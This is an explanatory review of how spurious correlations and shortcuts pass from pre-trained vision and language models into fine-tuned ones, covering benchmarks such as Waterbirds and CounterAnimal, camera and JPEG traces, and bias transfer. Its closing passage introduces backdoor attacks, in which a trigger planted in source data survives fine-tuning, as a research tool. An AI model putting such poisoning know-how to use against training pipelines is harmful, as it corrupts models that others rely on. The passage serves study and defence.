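# Transfer learning and spurious correlations: whether pre-trained models carry robustness to new tasks

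## What does it mean for robustness or a shortcut to transfer?

In transfer learning, developers build a model for one task by adapting a source model already trained on another. Pre-training produces this source model from a large, general dataset. For images this has often been ImageNet, whose standard version holds about 1.3 million labelled photographs; for language it is many gigabytes of text. Developers then adapt the model to a target task, which has its own and usually far smaller dataset, such as a few thousand photographs of birds or the X-rays of a single hospital. This tends to give better accuracy at lower cost than training from scratch (from random starting weights), and most machine-learning systems now begin this way.

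Most layers of a neural network turn the input into a list of numbers, called features, and a final layer weighs those features to pick a label. In linear probing, the developer freezes the layers that produce the features and trains only a new final layer. In full fine-tuning, the developer continues training all the weights. Full fine-tuning is typically more accurate on data that resemble the target dataset (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024, *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*). Some source models can be used without adaptation. For example, CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with captions, can sort photographs into classes that the user describes in words. This is called zero-shot classification.

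Either way, the new model starts from the old features. Features that respond to beaks and feathers help it learn to classify birds. But if the old features respond more strongly to forests and lakes, the model may rely on the background instead of the bird.

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general, and a shortcut is a prediction rule that a model has learned from such a link. A core feature, by contrast, determines the label wherever the model is used. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, write an image as x = ρ(z_inv, z_e), where z_inv represents the core features (such as webbed feet), z_e represents features of the surroundings, and ρ is the process that turns both into pixels. Standard training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises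 the average loss over the training set. This objective does not distinguish z_inv from z_e. If the surroundings predict the label, using them lowers the loss, and networks also tend to rely on whatever is easiest to learn (simplicity bias).

Such failures also occur outside the laboratory. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) cites chest X-ray classifiers that relied on traces of the scanner and failed at new hospitals, and hate-speech detectors that relied on the writer's dialect.

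### Waterbirds

Much of the vocabulary of the field is easiest to learn from one artificial dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of the photographs in an existing collection and pasted them onto landscapes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, all other species as landbirds. The water backgrounds are oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds are two kinds of forest. In the training set about 95 per cent of the birds of each kind sit on the matching background. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, give these counts for the 4,795 training images:

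| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that labels an image "waterbird" whenever the background is water, regardless of the bird, gets 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 images right, or 95.0 per cent. It gets all 184 landbirds on water and all 56 waterbirds on land wrong.

Each cell of the table is a group, made up of the examples that share both a label and a value of the spurious feature. The 240 images in the two small groups are counterexamples, the only training images that the shortcut mislabels. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. The background rule has an average accuracy of 95 per cent but a worst-group accuracy of zero.

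Sagawa and colleagues instead split each kind of bird evenly between land and water in the validation and test sets, because otherwise there would be too few rare cases to measure. A reconstruction of the dataset in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) has a held-out split of 467 landbirds on land, 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each. On that split, the background rule gets 600 of 1,199 right, or 50 per cent. Average accuracies are not always comparable across papers. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the skewed training set, which puts the background rule back at about 95 per cent, while Roder and Schweighofer use the plain average. Worst-group accuracy is the same under both conventions.

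Real networks fall somewhere between the background rule and a competent birdwatcher. In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-50, a common image network, until it classified every training image correctly, including all 240 counterexamples. On the test set its accuracy averaged 97.3 per cent but was only 60.0 per cent on the worst group. Worst-group accuracy also depends heavily on the training settings. It fell to 21.3 per cent with a strong penalty on large weights, and to 6.7 per cent when training stopped after a single pass over the data. With other settings Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, got 74.9 per cent from the same kind of network, and Roder and Schweighofer got 74.9 again in June 2026. A difference of ten points between two papers may therefore mean very little, though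 it usually means more within one paper.

As a remedy, Sagawa and colleagues proposed group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss, and so needs a group label for every training example. With the strong penalty on large weights, Group DRO reached 84.6 per cent accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 21.3 per cent for standard training with the same penalty.

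Waterbirds has a weakness as a benchmark for transfer, because ImageNet already contains many birds. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that for most source models, training on Waterbirds improved the features very little, if at all. They advise against using it as the main measure of feature learning when large-scale pre-training is involved. Waterbirds is a good test of whether a model uses the core features it already has, but not of its ability to learn new ones.

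### Faces, sentence pairs and comments

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits, with 162,770 for training. The usual task is to tell blond hair from dark, and the spurious feature is gender. The smallest group, blond men, has only 1,387 pictures. In 2019 experiments by Sagawa and colleagues, models trained the standard way had an average accuracy of 94.8 per cent, but only 41.1 per cent on the worst group.

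MultiNLI is a language dataset with the same problem. Each example pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, and they used words such as "never" and "nothing" disproportionately in contradictions. Based on the group counts that Kirichenko and colleagues list, 76 per cent of the hypotheses with such a word are contradictions, compared with 30 per cent of the rest.

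MultiNLI contains another spurious correlation, unrelated to negation. When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the answer is usually entailment. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 training pairs that fit this rule and 261 that break it. To detect models that rely on the rule, they built a test set called HANS, using sentence templates to make 30,000 pairs, half of which break it. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". On the pairs that break the rule, four models trained on MultiNLI mostly scored under 10 per cent, where guessing would give 50. One of the four was BERT, a pre-trained language model that was among the best available at the time.

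In Quora Question Pairs (QQP), a model must decide whether two questions mean the same thing. About 1,000 of the pairs use the same words in a different order, and 80 per cent of those are paraphrases, so a model can do well by ignoring word order. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, tested for this shortcut by swapping words inside real sentences, for example changing "flights from New York to Florida" to "flights from Florida to New York". Five people judged whether each pair had the same meaning. BERT scored over 90 per cent on QQP but 33 per cent on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions.

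Unlike Waterbirds, HANS and PAWS are separate test sets with their own sentences, but the training data still contain some examples that contradict the shortcuts. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) counted 727 counterexamples to the word-overlap rule among the 393,000 training pairs of MultiNLI (more than McCoy and colleagues had counted) and 247 counterexamples to the word-order shortcut among the 364,000 of QQP. These make up about 0.2 and 0.07 per cent of the pairs, compared with 5 per cent of the training examples in Waterbirds.

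In CivilComments, models must detect toxic comments on online articles, and the spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity. In the training set, 16 per cent of the comments that mention one are toxic, about twice the rate among the others, so a model can learn to treat the word "Muslim" or "gay" as evidence of toxicity. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) pair each of eight identities with each label, toxic or non-toxic, and score a model by its result on the worst of the 16 groups. The groups overlap because a comment can mention several identities.

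These benchmarks don't all measure the same thing. When Bell and colleagues compared published results for 22 training methods, the best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, another image benchmark. To find out why, they trained two models on each dataset, one in the standard way and one with extra weight on small groups. They then computed a statistic K, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct labels of the worst test group. A high K means that the task is hard because of the spurious correlation. K is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and 1.00 for CivilComments, but −0.15 for MultiNLI with its negation groups. Something other than negation words seems to make the worst group of MultiNLI difficult, so a gain there is weak evidence that a model has stopped using a shortcut. This objection does not apply to HANS, which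 targets word overlap.

### Effective robustness

Worst-group accuracy does not distinguish robustness from better overall performance. Pre-trained models are usually better at the whole task, so one would expect them to do better on the hard cases too. Testing whether pre-training adds robustness beyond that requires a separate measure.

The measure comes from work on distribution shift, any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A shift may change how often familiar kinds of input occur, or it may introduce new kinds. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) took 78 models trained on ImageNet in ordinary ways and plotted each one's accuracy on the usual test set against its accuracy on a shifted one. On rescaled axes, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line for ImageNetV2,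 a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, and close to one for several other shifts, so for models of this kind, accuracy on the usual test set predicts accuracy under the shift.

Effective robustness is how far a model's accuracy under the shift lies above that line. Suppose models trained from scratch that reach 80 per cent on the ordinary test get 60 per cent under the shift. If a pre-trained model also reaches 80 per cent on the ordinary test but gets 67 per cent under the shift, its effective robustness is 7 percentage points. Taori and colleagues write this as ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)), where acc₁ and acc₂ are the model's ordinary and shifted accuracies and β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts from acc₁.

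Suppose another pre-trained model gets 90 per cent on the ordinary test and 72 per cent under the shift, and the line predicts 72 for any model at 90. Most people would rather deploy this model, but its effective robustness is zero, because a model trained from scratch with the same ordinary accuracy would do just as well under the shift. Two researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether pre-training helped the same model, if one reports raw accuracy on hard examples and the other reports effective robustness.

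This measure is only as reliable as the line's fit to the data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same strong relationship for satellite images and wildlife photographs, but a weaker one for some artificial image corruptions and for tissue slides from different hospitals. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data and irrelevant features together can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under the shift. They also showed that shortcut features can contribute to this reversal. Careful researchers therefore check that the line exists before measuring distances from it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues study only shifts where it does.

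### Inherited shortcuts and shortcuts in the target data

A shortcut in an adapted model can come from a spurious correlation in either the pre-training data or the target data. In the first case, the source model's features already contain the shortcut before adaptation, and if it persists afterwards, researchers call this bias transfer. In the second case, the model learns the shortcut while it adapts.

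A model's reliance on the background in Waterbirds can come from the target data or from pre-training. When Roder and Schweighofer removed the 240 counterexamples from the training set but kept the same source model, worst-group accuracy under standard training fell from 74.9 to 33.4 per cent. The change in the target data caused the drop, and the ImageNet features did not prevent it. Roder and Schweighofer also tested models zero-shot, with no training on Waterbirds, so any reliance on the background in these models must come from pre-training. CLIP got 31.5 per cent on its worst group, and Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from 2025, got 70.6 per cent even with an instruction to ignore the background.

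It is less certain how much of the zero-shot failure comes from a background shortcut. Waterbirds images are cut-and-paste composites, and *SpurLens* (2025), a study of spurious cues in multimodal language models, warns that such models may err because the pictures look odd, though it still treats the gaps it found on Waterbirds as a sign of real spurious correlations. CLIP also apparently has trouble with the bird categories themselves, since it averaged only 60.0 per cent over all images, while a model that always answered "landbird" would score about 78 per cent on a test set with the usual mix of birds.

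The two routes call for different experiments. To study inherited shortcuts, a researcher plants a bias in the pre-training data, adapts the model on target data free of that bias, and checks whether the model still has it. To study protection, the researcher leaves the bias in the target data and varies the source model. Protection is hard to achieve. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that spurious correlations were significantly harder for models than the other shifts it tested, even when several of those were combined. The two experiments can also give different answers, since a source model may pass on a shortcut of its own and still make better use of the few counterexamples in the target data than a model trained from scratch.

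## How do shortcuts enter a model during pre-training?

A source model acquires shortcuts much as a Waterbirds classifier does, by learning cues that help it predict the label or caption. But nobody chose or has fully listed the correlations in a dataset of a billion web images. Some are obvious, such as polar bears appearing on snow. Others are invisible to people, and these are easier to study because a researcher can strengthen or weaken them without changing what the pictures show.

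### Traces of the camera and the file format

The lens, exposure, sharpening, resizing and JPEG compression (which shrinks the image file) all leave faint patterns in a photograph's pixels. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested whether these patterns show up in the features of 47 encoders, the networks that turn images into features. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its features to predict which of six JPEG settings an image had. With the best caption-trained encoders, accuracy exceeded 80 per cent, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. To test for the camera, they masked the central 95 per cent of each picture, which hid nearly all of its content. The features of every caption-trained encoder could still be used to pick the correct manufacturer from nine more than 20 per cent of the time, compared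 with 11 per cent for guessing.

These traces can change what a model recognises. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then used one picture from each pair to search for the other. An encoder that found the match almost every time could fall below 85 per cent accuracy when all the non-matching pictures came from the same type of camera as the query.

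In *Invisible Shortcuts* (August 2026), Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues traced the problem to the pre-training data, where different subjects tend to come with different camera settings. On the web, pictures with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and pictures of birds and kitchens differ in exposure time. Detecting a long lens therefore helps a network predict "football".

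Their first measure, metadata prediction, is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts the camera or file setting from frozen features. A high value shows that the features contain the trace, but not that it affects recognition, so they also measure distraction. For example, they label a test photograph of a hummingbird by finding the reference images with the most similar features. In one run, the reference hummingbirds share the test image's JPEG setting and all other reference images have a different one. In the other run, the hummingbirds have the different setting and all other reference images share the test image's. Distraction is the gap between the two accuracies, Δ = |A_pos-same − A_neg-same|, and it is zero if compression makes no difference. For cameras, Δ is the corresponding gap in the search test with paired photographs.

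Stojnić and colleagues first compared two existing datasets, ImageNet-1k (the standard version, with 1,000 categories) and the larger ImageNet-21k, with about 21,000. They measured the link between category and JPEG setting with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. It was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k. Across four architectures, the models pre-trained on ImageNet-21k encoded more metadata, and the metadata interfered more with their performance. That fits the hypothesis, but this comparison alone is weak evidence because the datasets also differ in size and number of categories.

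The controlled experiment by Stojnić and colleagues is better evidence. They combined 11 quality levels with two ways of storing colour to get 22 JPEG labels, and randomly assigned one to each ImageNet-1k category. They then recompressed every training image, using its category's label with probability p and a random label otherwise, so that Cramér's V between label and category was roughly equal to p. At p = 100 per cent, the JPEG label narrows an image's category to about 45 of the 1,000.

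With p at zero, a ResNet-50 trained on these images encoded almost nothing about JPEG settings. The same network trained on unaltered ImageNet encoded more, which suggests that the original dataset contains a usable correlation. Metadata prediction and distraction both rose with p. At high p, accuracy fell on the ordinary test set but rose on a test set compressed in the same way as the training set, as one would expect from a shortcut. The result also held for two vision transformers (a newer type of image network), and when the researchers tied categories to image size instead of compression.

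The networks also revealed more about image properties that the experiment had not tied to the categories, such as resizing, camera maker and aperture, so they seem to have learned to keep low-level pixel detail in general. A layer-by-layer analysis supports this. The early layers of every network picked up the JPEG trace. In the deeper layers, the trace faded in the network trained on ordinary ImageNet but kept getting clearer in the one trained on strongly correlated data. Pre-training thus affects whether a network discards a trace that its early layers detect in either case.

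Captions have a similar effect. Re-LAION-2B is a collection of about two billion captioned web images, about 40 million of which include the camera's record of its settings. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and drew three subsets of 6.4 million images each. In the natural sample, Cramér's V between topic and camera settings was 0.255. They raised it to 0.396 in one subset by keeping only the 40 most common topics for each combination of settings, and lowered it to 0.166 in another by evening out the topics. These values are not comparable with the ImageNet ones, which concern JPEG settings. They then trained encoders with CLIP's objective, which is to match each image to its own caption among many others. The stronger correlation consistently increased distraction and worsened recognition, while the weaker one tended to reduce distraction and improve recognition.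 Metadata prediction showed no clear pattern, so the evidence for captions comes from distraction.

### Repairing the traces, and a use for them

Stojnić and colleagues tested two repairs. One is augmentation, the random alteration of images during training. Their standard recipe already included some, and they added colour changes, blurring and conversion to grey. The other, adversarial repair, works on a finished encoder. It adds one linear layer on top of the frozen features and trains a classifier to read the JPEG setting from that layer's output. Then it adjusts the layer to make the classifier's answers as uninformative as possible while keeping the features close to the originals, and repeats the cycle ten times. For a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet-1k, the results were as follows, in per cent, with distraction in percentage points:

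| Repair | JPEG setting predicted | Camera maker predicted | Category accuracy | Distraction by JPEG | Distraction by camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3 | 23.8 | 78.2 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Extra augmentation | 30.7 | 21.4 | 77.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Adversarial | 31.2 | 19.4 | 77.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Both | 24.7 | 18.9 | 76.5 | 0.3 | 1.6 |

Random guessing would be right 17 per cent of the time for the JPEG setting and 11 per cent for the camera maker, so the traces shrink but don't disappear. Adversarial repair trained only on JPEG labels also reduced sensitivity to cameras. Together, the two repairs lowered this network's accuracy by 1.7 points, but on larger ready-made encoders such as CLIP, adversarial repair left accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly.

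Both repairs also helped under some distribution shifts. Extra augmentation raised the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings, from 26.4 to 30.0 per cent. Some of that gain may be unrelated to metadata, since training on grey images should help with drawings anyway. Adversarial repair is a cleaner test of metadata's role because it changes only the features of a finished model. It helped most on the encoders most sensitive to metadata, and sometimes harmed those that were less sensitive, such as DINOv2, an encoder that Meta trained without labels.

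Sensitivity to pixel traces can help a network detect generated images, which differ from photographs in such details. The networks that Stojnić and colleagues had trained on strong JPEG correlations were noticeably better at this than the one trained on ordinary ImageNet, but that network averaged only 57.3 per cent over 19 kinds of generated image, where guessing gives 50. The researchers think this sensitivity partly explains why CLIP's features work well for detecting fakes. They also trained networks entirely on images from the generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with the same JPEG settings. These networks were about as sensitive to metadata as those trained on real photographs. Apparently the generator had reproduced traces from its own training data, so replacing photographs with synthetic images would not remove them.

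### Visible shortcuts in ImageNet classifiers

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, built a method for finding visible cues in ImageNet. It selects the individual neurons that contribute most to each category, and people then judge whether each neuron responds to the object or to something else. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) counts 630 spurious features found this way, in 357 of the 1,000 categories.

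Neuhaus and colleagues use a stricter standard, calling a spurious feature harmful only if it triggers the category when no object of that category is in the picture. For each category, they looked for the main directions in which the network's features vary across the training images and generated an image that strongly activates each direction. If an image for "hummingbird" shows a bird feeder but no bird, the feeder may be a harmful feature. One person checked all 1,000 categories in about 13 hours, and 322 harmful features in 233 categories remained after a second person's review.

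A feeder is visible in about 15 per cent of ImageNet's hummingbird training images, and part of one is visible in another 15 per cent. That was enough for four ImageNet classifiers to label photographs of empty feeders "hummingbird". They gave the same label to bees on a feeder, although "bee" is also an ImageNet category. They also labelled graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. Ordinary test accuracy can miss these errors completely, because the shortcut gives the right answer on a test set where feeders appear only with hummingbirds.

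Neuhaus and colleagues collected 75 photographs for each of 100 harmful features, each showing the feature without the object. A model's score is the chance that it rates a real picture of the category above one of these photographs, so a perfect model scores 1. ConvNeXt-L, a large convolutional network, scored 0.803 when trained on ImageNet-1k alone and 0.910 when pre-trained on ImageNet-21k first. A version pre-trained on two billion captioned images scored 0.879. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that bird feeders and eucalyptus are categories of their own in ImageNet-21k, so a network trained on it has to distinguish feeders from hummingbirds.

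### CLIP and animals in unusual places

Tests like this one may overstate the robustness of models trained on other data. Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if it misled at least two of four ImageNet classifiers, so their test favours the mistakes that ImageNet classifiers make. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) raised this objection to the usual robustness tests for CLIP in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, and built a test called CounterAnimal from CLIP's own mistakes. They took wildlife photographs from the website iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and ran one CLIP model on them. They kept an animal if the model's accuracy differed by more than five percentage points between backgrounds. Photographs with the background where accuracy was highest formed the "easy" group, and those with the background where it was lowest formed the "hard"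 group. This left 45 kinds of animal and about 13,100 photographs. The model recognised 97.6 per cent of polar bears on snow but 70.9 per cent on grass, and 87.8 per cent of vultures in the sky but 41.8 per cent in trees.

Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard group. The table gives results from Wang and colleagues for one architecture, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, trained on different data:

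| Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
| OpenAI's captions | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| LAION-400M captions | 73.1 | 52.2 | 20.9 |
| LAION-2B captions | 73.2 | 53.2 | 20.0 |
| DataComp-1B, filtered captions | 80.4 | 64.2 | 16.1 |
| DFN-2B, filtered captions | 85.0 | 70.6 | 14.4 |

The rows for ImageNet and DFN-2B are the most informative pair because both models get 85.0 per cent on the easy group. On the hard group the ImageNet model is 4.4 points better, so overall accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference. But CounterAnimal has the same weakness as the test it responds to. Wang and colleagues selected backgrounds on which CLIP does poorly, so CLIP models should be expected to do worse on them than models that rely on different shortcuts. The model used for the selection has the largest drop, 30.2 points. Still, the test establishes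 that CLIP models trained on different web collections share many weaknesses.

*Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) argues that backgrounds cannot explain the whole gap between the easy and hard photographs. In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) tried to measure how much of the gap backgrounds explain. They hid groups of similar image patches from CLIP, one group at a time, to find the region that mattered most for each prediction. The model they tested misclassified 32.1 per cent of the easy photographs and 46.6 per cent of the hard ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Only 6.2 per cent of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3 per cent of those on hard ones came mainly from the background, which accounts for about 1.4 points of the gap. Most errors were confusions between similar species, such as a jaguar taken for a cheetah. Pose also differed between the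 easy and hard photographs of flamingos.

This critique probably goes too far in the other direction. Suppose CLIP recognises polar bears partly by the snow. It may then confuse a polar bear on grass with another species, even though the bear is still the most important region of the image. Agarwal and colleagues would count this as a confusion between species, although the missing snow caused it. Their own new test, COVAR, suggests that backgrounds matter more. They used an image editor to place objects from 33 ImageNet categories on 20 backgrounds each, and the same CLIP model scored 23.8 points lower on average than on the original photographs. The drop ranged from almost nothing in some categories to more than 50 points in others, though some of it may come from the editing. When they shrank the objects, the share of errors due to the background roughly doubled in most of the 18 caption-trained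 encoders they tested.

Multimodal language models, which answer questions about images and often contain a CLIP encoder, have similar problems. *SpurLens* found that they recognise objects less well without the usual surrounding cues, and that these cues can make them report absent objects more than ten times as often. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 kinds of spurious correlation from the mistakes of OpenAI's GPT-4o on real questions about images. The best of 15 models tested in mid-2025 answered 37.1 per cent correctly. The score is low partly because the benchmark was built from questions that a strong model had got wrong, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

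### Labels, captions or neither

Wang and colleagues argue that captions don't protect a model from shortcuts, even though they describe an image more fully than a single label does, and prove this for a simplified version of CLIP. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1. The animal gives a signal with mean y and variance σ², and the background gives a less noisy signal with mean μa, where a equals y with probability p. Suppose p is close to 1 and μ ≥ (σ² + 2)/2. On images where the background indicates the wrong label, the error rate is then at least about 1 − Φ(κ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and κ has the numerator σ² + 2 − 2μp. This numerator is about zero or negative, so the error rate is at least about one half, which is no better than guessing.

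The theorem assumes that the background is a stronger and cleaner signal than the animal, and that the two almost always agree, so it covers the cases where a model is most likely to learn a shortcut. It doesn't show that captions are worse than labels. In a follow-up experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on objects whose background colour matched their category 80 per cent of the time. Training with captions gave no real advantage over training with labels, even when the captions named the background colour.

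Self-supervised training uses neither labels nor captions. DINO, for example, trains one network to match another network's output on a different view of the same image. Ramos and colleagues found that JPEG settings affected self-supervised encoders such as DINO the least and affected caption-trained encoders the most. Stojnić and colleagues suggest this is because self-supervised encoders have no categories or captions to predict, so a link between cameras and subjects does not help them. A camera trace can still help match two views of one photograph, though strong augmentation makes it less reliable.

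The effect of the training objective is hard to separate from that of the augmentation that usually comes with it. When Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model with DINOv2's colour augmentations, it became much less sensitive to file processing and somewhat less sensitive, though not consistently, to the camera. This suggests captions are not the main problem. But SigLIP, a caption-trained encoder from Google, encodes less about JPEG settings than other caption-trained models even though it was trained without heavy augmentation, and some label-trained ConvNeXt networks are almost as sensitive as CLIP.

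The results for visible cues are just as mixed. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) compared three ViT-B/16 models on ImageNet in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. They removed one image patch at a time and measured the drop in the model's confidence in the right answer. They then divided the largest drop outside the box around the object by the largest drop inside it. On images that all three models got right, this ratio averaged 0.35 for DINO, 0.64 for the model trained with labels, and 0.68 for MAE. Like DINO, MAE is self-supervised, but it learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, including the background, which may be why it does no better than the model trained with labels. On harder images, the three models had similar ratios, between 0.83 and 0.94.

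In that study, space bars, ice-hockey pucks and ping-pong balls were the three worst categories for all three models. These objects are tiny, so the keyboard or the players count as "outside" the object and are much easier to see. Kang and colleagues also found images where a watermark mattered more than the object. The models were trained in very different ways, so the overlap in their results suggests that many of these cues come from ImageNet itself.

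Comparisons between CLIP and ImageNet models depend heavily on the test. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers to a set of spurious cues, 50 of which came from Neuhaus and colleagues' work on ImageNet. CLIP did much worse with ambiguous words, such as "crane", and with text inside the image.

### Why more data need not mean fewer shortcuts

A larger sample of the same web contains the same correlations. If most photographs of polar bears show snow, collecting five times as many does not change the proportion, and a model only learns the correlation more reliably. On CounterAnimal, training ViT-B/16 on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, which has about a fifth as many images, reduced the drop by less than one point. OpenAI's model, trained on 400 million pairs, had a smaller drop than the one trained on LAION-2B. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language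 Models* (2022) reported that OpenAI's CLIP was more sensitive to the background on Waterbirds than CLIPpy, a modified version trained on only 12 million pairs.

CLIP is also more accurate on images of things that often appear together in its training data. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) generated images of common and unusual pairs of objects and compared CLIP's accuracy on them with how much more often than chance the pictured concepts appear together in the pre-training captions. The correlation was 0.99, with an accuracy gap of 18 per cent, and larger models helped only a little.

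Filtering the training data seems to help more than adding to it. On CounterAnimal, the DataComp and DFN models, which were trained on strictly filtered image-caption pairs, had smaller drops in accuracy than models trained on LAION data. Agarwal and colleagues also credit curated data with reducing reliance on the background, but their numbers are less clear. For the larger ViT-L/14, the background caused 15.7 per cent of errors on COVAR's changed backgrounds with DataComp data and 16.9 per cent with LAION-2B. For the smaller ViT-B/32, the figure was 23.6 per cent with DataComp and only 14.0 per cent with OpenAI's data, although those two models also differ in image resolution.

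Larger models trained on the same data do better on CounterAnimal. With LAION-2B, the accuracy drop falls from 20.0 points for ViT-B/16 to 10.6 for ViT-bigG, the largest model tested. The advantage is less clear on COVAR. ViT-bigG makes fewer errors than ViT-L/14, but the background causes about 7 errors per 100 images in both models, which is a slightly larger share of ViT-bigG's errors.

Web-scale data can still improve robustness. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that most resembled the usual robustness tests. Models trained on the remaining images still did far better on those tests than ImageNet models of similar ordinary accuracy, so training on similar images does not fully explain their advantage.

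New data help with a particular shortcut when they break the correlation behind it. ImageNet-21k, for example, has separate categories for feeders and eucalyptus, and models pre-trained on it were less likely to mistake feeders for hummingbirds or eucalyptus for koalas. But its categories are also more closely tied to JPEG settings than those of ImageNet-1k, and models pre-trained on it were more sensitive to compression.

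## Do inherited shortcuts survive training on a new task?

A developer who downloads a source model cannot change its pre-training data, but can clean the much smaller target dataset. Whether that is enough depends on whether inherited shortcuts survive fine-tuning. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested the "bias transfer hypothesis", the idea that stereotypes a language model learns in pre-training carry over into its behaviour on a specific task after fine-tuning. On two classification tasks, reducing the source model's bias did little to reduce discrimination after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data explained more of the discrimination, though pre-training still played a role.

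In *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that image classifiers often keep biases from pre-training after training on a new task, even when the target data don't support them.

### The linear argument

Salman and colleagues start with a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the input x by a weight and adds the results to get a score, wᵀx. The function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns the score into a probability. A bias of the source model is a direction v in the input space to which the classifier is very sensitive, meaning that |wᵀv| is large.

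Adaptation starts from the source weights and adjusts them in small steps, each of which follows the gradient of the loss on some target examples. For an input xᵢ with label yᵢ (0 or 1), the gradient of the logistic loss is

∇ℓ(w) = (σ(wᵀxᵢ) − yᵢ) · xᵢ

The part in brackets is a single number, so each step changes the weights by a multiple of a target input. Squared loss gives a different number but the same direction. After any number of steps, the total change is a weighted sum of target inputs, so the pre-trained weights stay unchanged in any direction perpendicular to all of those inputs.

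Suppose the inputs have three coordinates and the source weights are (0.5, 0, 2). The third coordinate records a feature, such as a yellow square, that is always 0 in the target data. The first target example is (1, 1, 0) with label 1. Its score is 0.5 and its probability 0.62, so the gradient is (0.62 − 1) × (1, 1, 0) = (−0.38, −0.38, 0). A step of size 1 against the gradient gives the weights (0.88, 0.38, 2). The second example is (1, −1, 0) with label 0. Its score is also 0.5, and the next step gives (0.26, 1.00, 2).

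The first two weights have adapted to the new task, but the third is still 2, and more training would not change it. The input (0, −1, 0) now has a score of −1, so the classifier gives it a 27 per cent probability of label 1. Adding the square changes the input to (0, −1, 1), which raises the score to +1 and the probability to 73 per cent, reversing the prediction. An ordinary test set from the target task would not reveal this, because its images have no squares either.

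Training on a small target dataset leaves a model's weights unchanged in most directions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and 1,000 images span at most 1,000 directions. A linear classifier on raw pixels would therefore keep its source weights in at least 149,528 directions. Few of these directions matter for real photographs, and the source weights in some may be useful. If pre-training has given a core feature the right weight in these directions, adaptation preserves that too. This fits the finding by Cohen-Wang and colleagues that pre-training can help with unfamiliar kinds of input but not with biases in the target data.

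### A yellow square on ImageNet's dogs

To test the idea on real networks, Salman and colleagues used the backdoor attack, a method from computer security. An attacker adds a fixed pattern, called a trigger, to some training images and relabels them all as one class. The trained model then tends to choose that class for any image with the trigger. Gu and colleagues had shown in 2017 that a trigger planted in the source data could still affect a stop-sign detector after fine-tuning.

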